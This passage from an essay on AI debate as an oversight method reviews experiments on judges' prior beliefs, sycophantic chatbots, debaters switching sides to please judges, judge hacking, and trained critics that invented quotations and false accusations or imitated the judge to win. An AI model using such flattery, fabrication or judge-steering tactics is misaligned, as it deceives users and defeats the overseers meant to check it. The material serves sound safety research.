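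This is strong evidence that a moderate cut in like-minded content over a few months does little to change political attitudes, but it is weaker evidence about like-minded discussion. The average participant in the experimental group saw 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. If around 7% of the missing posts were political, the experiment removed only three or four political posts a day. Participants were also more likely to react to or comment on the like-minded posts that remained. Many had already used Facebook for years, so any effect of that use would have predated the experiment.

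For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content but did not increase it. They add that increasing it could polarize people even if reducing it does not depolarize them.

Judges in AI debate differ from people scrolling through a feed mainly in how much attention they give to a single question. Someone scrolling sees a couple of hundred posts a day, mostly about other things, whereas a judge reads a sustained argument about one question and has to decide it. Finding that like-minded feeds don't strengthen people's views therefore doesn't rule out that a debate argument could strengthen a judge's.

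### When like-minded groups become more accurate

Under some conditions, contact with like-minded people brings a group closer to the truth. For *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) ran two web-based experiments with factual questions that tend to bring out partisan bias. People gave an estimate, saw the estimates of others in their own party, and then answered again. Their answers became more accurate and less polarized between the parties, although neither party had seen the other's estimates.

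An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true figure is 50, and five members of one party guess 52, 54, 60, 70 and 84. All five guesses are too high, and they average 64. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the guesses become more alike, but the average stays at 64 and the group is no more accurate. Now suppose the two people with the best guesses know the subject and keep their guesses, while the other three move halfway. The guesses become 52, 54, 62, 67 and 74, and the average falls to 61.8. The group improves because the people who were most wrong changed their minds the most. If a second party had guessed too low, the same process would raise its average, and the two parties would move closer together.

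The process can also go wrong. If the person who guessed 84 were the most confident or influential, the others would move toward 84. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of how concentrated influence is in a few people and how the initial estimates are distributed. Centola similarly limits the claim to "properly designed" networks in George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*.

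Becker and colleagues refute the idea that contact between members of the same party must make factual beliefs worse. But their participants improved by seeing numerical estimates, whereas group polarization usually involves people giving reasons and taking sides. An estimate can also improve and still lead to the wrong answer. In the example, the group's average error fell from 14 to 11.8, but the average estimate would still have given the wrong answer in a debate over whether the figure was above or below 60.

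### Is an agreeable chatbot like an agreeable friend?

AI models often flatter their users or agree with them too much, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot resembles a like-minded friend, but it is always available and can supply arguments that a friend might not know.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots affect political views in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which covers three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants first reported their views, such as how far they supported gun control, and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to different conditions (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain. Conversations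 with a disagreeable chatbot, which challenged their beliefs, had the opposite effect.

Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of two things sycophantic chatbots do, presenting facts for one side and validating the user. The one-sided facts drove the effect on extremity and certainty, while the validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This is close to the distinction between informational influence and wanting to fit in. A chatbot can apparently have some of the effect of a like-minded group even when the user has no group to fit in with.

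The results with disagreeable chatbots are encouraging for debate, but they fit poorly with trench warfare. Contradiction reinforced attitudes in the Norwegian experiments but weakened them with the chatbots. One possible reason is that a chatbot can answer a person's particular objections, which a fixed argument in a survey cannot. Another is that people may not see a chatbot as a member of a rival camp. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

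Participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A judge with a prior belief usually hears one debater who supports it and one who opposes it. A judge who suspects only the opposing debater of bias will discount only that debater's evidence, which was enough to change the verdict in the previous section's example. However, the participants did not watch two chatbots argue. In a debate, the opposing debater can point out what the agreeable one left out, which might reduce this difference in trust.

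*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 paper in *Science*, found a similar effect in personal quarrels. The 11 AI models it tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal behavior. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict. An earlier version, Cheng (2025), had two experiments with 1,604 people, one of which used live conversations. Participants trusted and preferred the sycophantic models, so developers who train on users' approval have an incentive to keep models sycophantic.

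### Extremity, certainty and accuracy

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they exposed people to different things and measured different outcomes.

| Study | What people encountered | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion* | Discussion in like-minded groups of four to six | Extremity | Increased |
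| Karlsen and colleagues | Confirming, contradicting or two-sided arguments | Reinforcement of attitudes | Similar for confirming and contradicting arguments, weaker for two-sided ones |
| Buder and colleagues | Comments on alternative medicine | Wish to reply; extremity | Preferred replying to opponents; more extreme only with a friendly majority |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A feed with a third less like-minded content | Eight attitude measures, including extremity and belief in false claims | No measurable effect |
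| Becker and colleagues | Numerical estimates from people in the same party | Accuracy; gap between parties | More accurate, smaller gap |
| Rathje and colleagues | Conversation with a sycophantic or disagreeable chatbot | Extremity and certainty | Both rose with sycophancy and fell with disagreement |
| *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* | Advice from a sycophantic model about a personal conflict | Conviction of being right | Increased |

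Only Becker and colleagues made accuracy their main outcome, and they found that it improved. Nyhan and colleagues asked about false claims, which comes close to measuring accuracy, and found no change. So there is reasonable evidence that like-minded discussion and agreeable chatbots can make people more extreme or more certain, but much less evidence that they make people wrong more often. The evidence is also mostly about politics. Discussions of science are closer to many of the questions that developers would want debate to settle, but the Royal Society found limited research on whether echo chambers exist in those discussions online.

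Greater certainty can still do harm if the judge already favors the wrong answer. If a week of talking with like-minded people raised the even-handed judge's confidence in the false answer from 60% to 80% before the debate in the previous section, the honest debater would need an argument with a likelihood ratio above 8 to win, instead of above 3.

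## How could AI debaters profit from what a judge already believes?

A debater can benefit from a judge's existing view without strengthening it. If the judge already leans toward a false answer, the debater arguing for that answer starts ahead, and training rewards that debater whenever the lead is large enough to win. Whether debate still teaches AI systems to tell the truth depends on how often false answers win this way.

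Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. If a judge is biased but willing to adjust when someone points out the bias, honest debaters have a reason to point it out, and the verdicts may end up less biased than the judge was. Other judges readily accept misleading evidence for what they already believe and reject any argument showing that the evidence is wrong. Such judges would teach debaters to supply more misleading evidence.

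If this is right, debate would work with judges above some threshold of ability and fail with judges below it. Irving and Askell say that the threshold is only an intuition and that nobody knows whether people are above it. They also say that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many.

### A judge who sometimes follows a belief

A small model shows how a threshold could arise. Suppose that with probability b, the judge simply votes for the answer they believed before the debate. Otherwise they weigh the arguments, and then they find the true answer with probability q. If the judge's belief is false, the honest debater wins only when the judge weighs the arguments and gets them right. The probability of this is:

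(1 − b) × q

If the belief is true, the honest debater also wins whenever the judge follows it:

b + (1 − b) × q

With q = 0.8, the honest debater's chances of winning are:

| b | Judge's belief is false | Judge's belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 84% |
| 0.375 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 96% |

When the judge's belief is false, the honest debater loses more than half the time once b exceeds 0.375. Training then rewards debaters for defending the false belief, even though the judge is right four times out of five when they weigh the arguments.

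The threshold also depends on how hard the arguments are to judge. It is 1 − 1/(2q), where q is the probability that a judge who weighs the arguments is right. If q is 0.6, the false case wins more than half the time once b exceeds about 0.17. If such judges are always right, b has to exceed 0.5.

Training can turn a small difference between judges into a large difference between the systems they train. In a crude model, a system starts out equally likely to argue for either answer, and each round of training multiplies the odds that it argues for the true answer by that answer's win rate divided by the false answer's. A judge with a false belief and b = 0.3 picks the true answer 56% of the time, and after ten rounds the system argues for it 92% of the time. If b = 0.5, the judge picks the true answer 40% of the time, and after ten rounds the system argues for it less than 2% of the time.

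Measuring only a judge's average accuracy could miss this problem. Suppose a judge's beliefs are right on 80% of questions. If b = 0, the judge weighs the arguments and is right 80% of the time. If b = 0.8, the judge is right on 96% of the questions where their belief is true and 16% of those where it is false, which also averages 80%. But the honest debater is more likely to win every question with the first judge, while the dishonest debater is more likely to win the fifth of questions where the second judge's belief is false. Experimenters therefore need to report results separately for judges who start out right and those who start out wrong.

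The model oversimplifies in an important way by treating b and q as fixed traits of a judge. A debater can raise b by reminding the judge of what they already think, and the opponent can lower it by explaining why that belief is misleading here. In the log-odds model from the earlier section on weighing arguments, a strong enough argument can overcome almost any belief, but in the present model no argument can sway a judge who has stopped weighing them.

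### Adding judges who share the belief

As the first section explained, adding judges and taking a majority vote makes matters worse when a shared misconception leaves each judge more likely to be wrong than right. For example, if b = 0.5 and all the judges hold the same false belief, each has only a 40% chance of picking the true answer.

Developers could instead reward each debater with its share of the votes. The honest debater would still expect 40% of them, however many judges took part. Adding judges would only reduce random variation, so the debater arguing the false case would get close to 60% of the votes in almost every debate, and the rewards would favor the false case more consistently.

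It helps the honest debater if the judges believe different things. Suppose half of a large panel holds the false belief and the other half holds the true one. If the honest debater can expect 40% of the votes from the first half and 90% from the second, that makes 65% overall. At these rates, the honest debater can expect a majority as long as fewer than four fifths of the judges start out mistaken.

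In 2026 experiments with AI judges, Carro and colleagues built panels from copies of one model and gave most members of each panel the same false belief. Majority voting preserved the error, and larger panels did no better.

### Judge hacking

A debater that has learned which mistakes a judge makes can build its case so that the verdict depends on one of them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call for solutions to this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. Carro and colleagues summarize their argument as saying that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk.

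*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes recursive debates, in which the debaters zoom in on flaws until the remaining point is simple enough for a person to judge, as in the earlier example about counting primes. This assumes that the judge will decide that last point correctly.

Suppose a debater must defend a false answer with a twenty-step argument and has to put one false claim somewhere in it. The judge would rule correctly on nineteen steps but has a mistaken belief about the other. The debater would win one debate in twenty if it put the false claim in a random step, but if it knows about the judge's mistake, it will put the claim in that step. The honest debater then finds the claim, challenges it and explains what is wrong with it, but still loses because the judge already believes the claim.

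This judge is right about 95% of the steps, yet the dishonest debater can win every time, because the outcome depends on the judge's accuracy on the claims that a debater can steer the argument toward. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and his co-authors consider this worst case crucial. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments measure only the average case, because they gave the debaters fixed statements to defend.

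Steering can fail if the debater finds no plausible way to argue from the judge's mistake to the answer it has to defend, or if the honest debater brings other evidence. For example, a judge who is sure that snowier places are farther north could still accept that Rome is at the same latitude as Cape Cod.

Judge hacking can also exploit weaknesses unrelated to the subject of the debate. AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists limited attention and flawed reasoning alongside prior beliefs as sources of systematic error. It describes earlier OpenAI experiments with people in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. It also notes that people judge how far to trust an expert partly by the expert's tone and confidence.

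If a judge is swayed by confident language, either debater can benefit, and much of the advantage may cancel out if both learn to sound confident. A judge's false belief about the question helps only the debater defending the false answer, and the honest debater cannot copy that advantage. Experiments on rhetoric therefore show only part of the danger from prior beliefs.

### Choosing the side that the judge prefers

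How a debater can use a judge's belief depends on whether the debater chooses its own answer. If it does, it can argue for whatever the judge already believes.

A debater can win more often by siding with each judge than by arguing for the truth. If half of the earlier judges with b = 0.5 and q = 0.8 hold the true belief and half the false one, a debater that always argues for the truth wins 65% of its debates. A debater that knows each judge's belief and always argues for it, against an opponent who takes the other side, wins 75%, even though it argues for the false answer half the time. It wins 90% of debates before initially correct judges and 60% before initially mistaken ones.

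A debater that knows nothing about the individual judge cannot do this. Across many debates it can learn only which beliefs are common among judges, and here neither belief is more common, so it still does best by arguing honestly. A debater with information about individual judges can exploit any mistaken belief they hold, including rare ones.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether AI models choose their side in this way. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions. They kept the 145 questions on which every model stuck to its answer when the researchers reworded the question.

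They then told each model that it would have to persuade a judge, described the judge, and asked which side the model wanted to argue. They wrote each description to clash with the model's own view. For example, they told one model, which put duty above retribution, that its judge was a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice.

The models often switched to the side that the judge seemed likely to prefer. All four switched much less often when the researchers did not describe the judge. Having an opponent did not reliably discourage switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more in consultancy, where they had no opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more in debate.

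These models showed the tendency without being trained to win debates, and a debate reward could strengthen it. But the questions had no agreed answers, and a model that switches sides on a moral dilemma has not necessarily said anything false. It might not switch sides on a question of fact. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The experiment also cannot show whether switching helped the debaters, because the judge they were adapting to was only a description. The actual judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers told to be objective rather than act out that description.

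A debater that abandons its own view to please the judge may argue less persuasively, since the models won more often when they argued for what they believed. However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the models' views, it rated those that went against the models' beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues call this paradoxical and have no firm explanation for it.

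The judge's own views seem to have mattered too. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, across different debaters and both orders of the arguments. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favored the same side. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. It could also mean that one side of many of these dilemmas was easier to defend.

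### Adapting to the judge on an assigned side

Most debate experiments assign the sides, so a debater can't choose the popular answer, but it can still adapt its argument to the judge. A debater assigned to New York could open with snow if it suspects the judge associates snow with the north. If this raised b from 0.3 to 0.5, the honest debater's chance of winning would fall from 56% to 40%.

The honest debater can also start from what the judge believes and correct the part that misleads them. For example, the Rome debater might agree that colder places are usually nearer the pole, then explain why the sea makes Rome an exception. If this lowered b from 0.3 to 0.2, the honest debater's chance of winning would rise from 56% to 64%.

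Honest debaters may lose because they know too little about the judge. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between two experts on a question in theoretical computer science. The judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and so believed the dishonest expert. The honest expert could easily have corrected the misunderstanding, but didn't know what the judge was thinking. In a second debate, the organizers solved this by letting a judge ask questions throughout.

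Hiding judges' beliefs from the debaters protects against flattery but makes honest correction harder. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues recorded what judges believed but did not tell the debaters. That was a sensible choice for measuring how debate works by default, but the experiments don't show which side would gain more from knowing what judges believed.

### An experiment on manipulative rhetoric

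Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one debater uses rhetoric that exploits common weaknesses in human judgment. In each of four detective stories with known solutions, AI models debated which of two suspects was guilty. One was the real culprit, and the other was the innocent character whom readers of a mystery website had been most inclined to blame. The judges had not read the story. The researchers told the debaters to stick to its facts but let them interpret those facts differently.

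Each side gave one speech to set the scene, one to make its case and one to rebut the other side. For every story, Liu and colleagues produced one ordinary debate and sixteen manipulated ones, making 68 debates in total. In each manipulated debate, they rewrote one side's case and rebuttal to use one of four techniques. They rewrote the side accusing the culprit as often as the side accusing the innocent suspect, to separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

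| Technique | What the debater did | Shift toward that debater |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Arranged its evidence so that early information would dominate | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as false dilemmas and straw men | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Used technical or legalistic language that added no substance | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | Wrote at greater length, with an additional supporting reason | 11.1 points |

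The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they picked the culprit. Overall, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single technique had a statistically significant effect, because relatively few judges saw each one, and there was no sign that some worked better than others. The study is good evidence that the techniques as a group influenced judges, but it cannot show which of them did.

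Near an even split, a shift of 8.6 points equals a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, similar to the motive that Thaler measured with political messages. A shift that size would not win a debate for a side with almost no chance. But if honest debaters would otherwise win 55% of the time, it would lower that to about 46%, and training would then favor the dishonest side.

Some features of the design probably made the techniques look more effective than they would be in a real debate. Before showing the manipulated debates to people, Liu and colleagues tried them on six AI models and kept only those that moved at least one model's verdict toward the manipulated side and none away from it. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged from the ordinary debate, so the opponent never replied to the manipulation. A capable opponent could have pointed out the false dilemma or translated the jargon,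 which is how debate is supposed to protect the judge. The verbose debater also gave an extra reason, which may account for part of its advantage.

Speaking order seemed to make a larger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second, so the first speaker won about 60% of the verdicts in both cases. But the order was fixed within each story. The debater accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap in accuracy could partly reflect which mysteries were harder. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the AI judge favored the second speaker, who could read the first speaker's argument before replying in each round.

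Averaged over both orders, the judges were right only about 52% of the time. The truth had almost no advantage in these debates, so the experiment does not show how well the same rhetoric would work against a much stronger honest case.

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked judges whether they had noticed any bias in the debate. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the technique. Judges who identified the side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Recognizing the manipulation may have helped judges resist it. But because the question came after the verdict, some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

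Judges who cited physical evidence when explaining their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges toward such evidence, though they accept that the association does not prove this would help. Stories with prominent physical evidence may have been easier.

Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias because it is difficult to manipulate through text alone. This is understandable, since the bias depends on what each reader already believes, and all judges of a given debate read the same text. The experiment therefore tests weaknesses in how people respond to presentation, but provides little evidence about debaters who exploit a judge's existing belief about the question.

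Researchers could study this by recording each judge's belief and showing it to one debater. As a control, they could show the debater the belief of a different, randomly chosen judge. If knowing the actual judge's belief helped dishonest debaters more than honest ones, that would be direct evidence that debaters can take advantage of what a judge believes.

### Does training produce these tactics?

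Liu and colleagues instructed their debaters to be manipulative. A more important question for AI debate is whether debaters would learn on their own to manipulate judges because it wins debates.

In the mathematics experiment from the first section, Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, and it learned to include comments in its solutions that imitated the judge. About 90% of its solutions did this after 30% of the training, and almost all did after 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

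The critic stopped the worst of this behavior, although the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it with the correct answers. Staying near the peak matters more than raising it, because developers without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

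But the critic also had an incentive to exploit the judge. In early trials without word limits, its critiques became much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long answers. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this in their experiments but made subtle errors harder to explain.

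The reward influenced the critics more than their instructions did. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws, while others were told to make the strongest case against the solver. Both groups learned to point out genuine gaps in the reasoning but also to quibble over the wording of problems, and by the end they rarely conceded that a solution was right. This is a reason to doubt that telling debaters not to flatter the judge would be enough to stop them.

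The same force can also favor honesty. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction too, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Solving the problem correctly was apparently the easier way to win, as one would hope with a judge above the threshold.

The results were worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The critic invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and added capital letters for emphasis. These tactics easily swayed the judge. When the solver was allowed to reply, its accuracy returned almost to the level achieved with the stronger judge, but it also adopted capitals and accusations.

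According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results when they too trained models to debate mathematics before a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became easier to exploit during training. Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the setup, including easier problems that the model could mostly solve from the start. It is therefore uncertain how far debate training reduces judge hacking in general.

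Much depends on whether the judge checks what the debaters say. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate with consultancy on programming and logic problems, using five pairs of AI debaters and weaker AI judges, without training the debaters. In three pairs, debate reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, debate made no clear difference, and the judges checked answers far less often once a critic had spoken. These judges summarized the critic's objection as testimony instead of testing it. The critics in those two pairs were also no better than the judges at recognizing wrong answers, and five pairs are too few to tell which problem mattered more.

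Even a debater that knows the truth may struggle to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or its feedback too noisy. In the model above, a high b or a low q would produce this result.

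All of these judges were AI models deciding questions with checkable answers. Their biases toward length and emphatic language resemble those Liu and colleagues tested, and differ from a person's conviction about crime or vaccines. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive or sycophantic arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when there is no objective answer to check.

Research on political chatbots comes closer to testing real convictions, though the chatbots face no opposing debater. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade almost 77,000 people on 707 political issues. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their instructions by up to 27%. Personalizing the messages had a smaller effect. The most effective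 methods worked by getting models to supply a lot of information, and where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

This suggests that a debater might gain less from studying an individual judge than from producing many plausible claims, some of them false. An honest opponent could expose the kind of false claims that nobody challenged in the chatbot conversations, but only if it had enough space to answer them. A word limit helps here too, because it restricts how many claims the dishonest debater can make.

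None of these experiments trained debaters against human judges whose prior beliefs the researchers had recorded. Experiments with untrained debaters can't show whether trained ones would learn to exploit those beliefs because, as Irving and Askell warn, honesty may win against unpracticed liars but lose to practiced ones. A direct test would track the honest debater's win rate during training, separately for judges who were initially correct and judges who were initially mistaken. If the rate fell only with the mistaken judges, the debaters would be learning to exploit those judges' beliefs.

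## Do people with strong views judge AI debates accurately?

Two experiments have tested this directly. In both, people with opposing or mistaken beliefs were more accurate after an AI debate than before it. The gains were moderate, and judges who began with the wrong answer still ended with it more often than not. Neither experiment tested the hardest case, in which partisan judges decide partisan questions.

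### Judges who disagree about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as their topic because people hold strong, opposing views about it, but scientific papers settle many of the individual facts. They surveyed 650 Americans and picked 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views, and the other half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

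The judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against journal articles, including one that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. In each session, judges said whether a claim was true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. In the debates, they could question either side. The models could cite web pages, using factual sources to support the right answer and misinformation to support the wrong one.

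There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points (p < 0.01) |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points (p < 0.01) |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helped mainstream judges most, but they emphasize the last column, which compares debate with consultancy. The gap there is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and made skeptical judges more accurate. The debate column better shows whether skeptics can judge a debate, and they did about as well there as mainstream judges. A statistical model that adjusted for where judges lived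 and their experience with AI found no clear difference between the two groups after debate (p = 0.66).

Even the contrast between 15.2 and 4.7 points is uncertain. Rahman and colleagues tested whether the effect of a judge's beliefs depended on the method, and the result was not significant (p = 0.13). For the skeptics' 4.7 points, they report p < 0.01 in a figure caption but p = 0.2 in the text. The second value is much more plausible for a gap that small with about 220 sessions on each side.

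The evidence for an overall gain from debate is stronger (p < 0.01) than the evidence for a gain in either group alone, which is borderline. The published percentages imply p-values of about 0.03 for mainstream judges and 0.06 for skeptics, and both are understated because the calculation treats several sessions by the same person as independent.

The debates had more practiced and probably more careful judges than the consultancy sessions, which further weakens the comparison between them. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues invited only 51 of them back for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection cannot explain why those judges improved between their first and second answers, but it may explain part of the ten-point gap.

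### Judges who trusted a single adviser too much

When a consultant contradicted the judge, about 60% of judges changed their answer. Among judges who started with the right answer and faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one, only 49.3% stayed right. If motivated reasoning were the main problem, we would expect judges to dismiss a consultant who contradicted them.

Among judges whom the consultant contradicted, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% because more of them gave up a right answer than a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but resistance did not cause the drop. If all of these judges had kept their original answers, their accuracy would have stayed the same.

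The next table shows how often judges ended with the right answer, depending on what the consultant argued.

| Consultant's position | Mainstream judges | Skeptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and agreed with the judge | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Right, and contradicted the judge | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Wrong, and agreed with the judge | 9.3% | 27.7% |
| Wrong, and contradicted the judge | 39.5% | 60.9% |

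Mainstream and skeptical judges responded similarly to consultants who were right, but skeptical judges were much less likely to agree with consultants who were wrong. Overall, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 78% of sessions and skeptical judges in 67%. People who distrust official advice about a pandemic may also be warier of a confident AI, but this explanation is a guess, since the experiment did not measure trust. Such wariness would have helped them here, because the consultant was wrong about half the time, but it would hurt them with an adviser who was usually right. If we treat the sessions as independent, the gap between 39.5% and 60.9% has a p-value of about 0.01, but it is one of many gaps that a reader could pick out of this table.

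Consultancy also made judges overconfident. A Brier score measures how far stated confidence is from the correct answer, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Consultancy worsened the judges' score from 0.266 to 0.335, while debate improved it from 0.272 to 0.231. Among mainstream judges who started wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20 points after consultancy and by 10 after debate (p < 0.05 for the difference).

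Other research suggests that people who know an AI is usually right defer to it too readily. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult an AI model that they knew was usually right, and its own answer was correct on three of every four questions. Half of them first read an argument from the model for each possible answer. Those participants moved less toward the model's own answer and were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned that comparison. They were not significantly more accurate overall, because resisting the model also lowers accuracy when the model is right. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer the model gave.

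These participants had a prior belief about the AI rather than about the question, but judges in a real debate may have both. A system known to be very capable could win some verdicts on reputation, although neither side has a better reputation when two copies of the same system debate.

### Were confident judges harder to correct?

The debates themselves provide better evidence of stubbornness. Rahman and colleagues divided the sessions by how confident judges were in their first answers. The table shows how often judges then changed their minds, with p-values for the difference between debate and consultancy.

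| Initial confidence | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | Debate 61.5%, consultancy 53.6% (p = 0.55) | Debate 11.8%, consultancy 40.7% (p < 0.01) |
| 40–70 | Debate 50.0%, consultancy 46.5% (p = 0.67) | Debate 20.2%, consultancy 35.6% (p = 0.02) |
| 70–100 | Debate 33.3%, consultancy 41.9% (p = 0.29) | Debate 13.1%, consultancy 26.7% (p < 0.01) |

Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 61.5% of the unsure ones switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with 33.3% of the confident ones. This looks like entrenchment, but Rahman and colleagues did not test the difference, as their p-values compare only the two methods. Their percentages match counts of 16 out of 26 unsure judges and 23 out of 69 confident ones, which would give a p-value of roughly 0.02 if the sessions were independent. The pattern is probably real, but the estimate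 for unsure judges is based on very few sessions.

Random guessing alone doesn't explain why unsure judges changed their answers. If it did, those who started with the right answer would have abandoned it about as often as the others found it, but only 11.8% abandoned it.

The model from the previous section, in which a judge follows their earlier belief with probability b and otherwise finds the right answer with probability q, offers a rough way to measure this stubbornness. Across all the COVID-19 debates, 45% of initially mistaken judges ended up right, as did 85% of initially correct judges. The difference between these two figures is b:

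b = 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40

q = 0.45 ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.75

The same calculation gives a b of about 0.27 for unsure judges and 0.54 for confident ones. All of these estimates are probably too high, because people are more likely to start out wrong on tricky claims, and the arguments about those claims are probably harder to judge. In the model, that difficulty would show up as stubbornness.

Confident judges may have been slow to change their minds even without motivated reasoning. The even-handed judge in the earlier worked example, for instance, began 90% sure of the false answer and still favored it at the end.

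To separate the two explanations, one could check whether judges changed their minds less often when the right answer conflicted with their general view of the pandemic. Suppose two skeptics are equally confident and equally wrong. One thinks a treatment works when it doesn't, but has no particular attachment to it. The other thinks masks do nothing. If the mask skeptic changes their mind less often after equally strong debates, a motive is a likely reason. Rahman and colleagues report results by belief group and by confidence, but not by whether the right answer fit the judge's general view.

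### Judges with mistaken beliefs about unfamiliar science

For their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people would have beliefs but few strong feelings. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as quantum computers, nuclear fusion and images of black holes.

Each judge first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that fly faster than sound. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that roughly half the judges had answered correctly. Each judge then chose between two more specific statements. In the supersonic example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, restricting an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and gave up after concluding that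 such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will naturally prefer the false statement.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, then debated the two statements in three rounds of up to 100 words per turn. The judge read the debate and chose again. Each judge saw only one debate, so none could improve with practice, as the judges in the COVID-19 study might have.

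Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who talked to a consultant instead, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8% (p = 1.0). Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than in debate, where it rose from 58 to 68.

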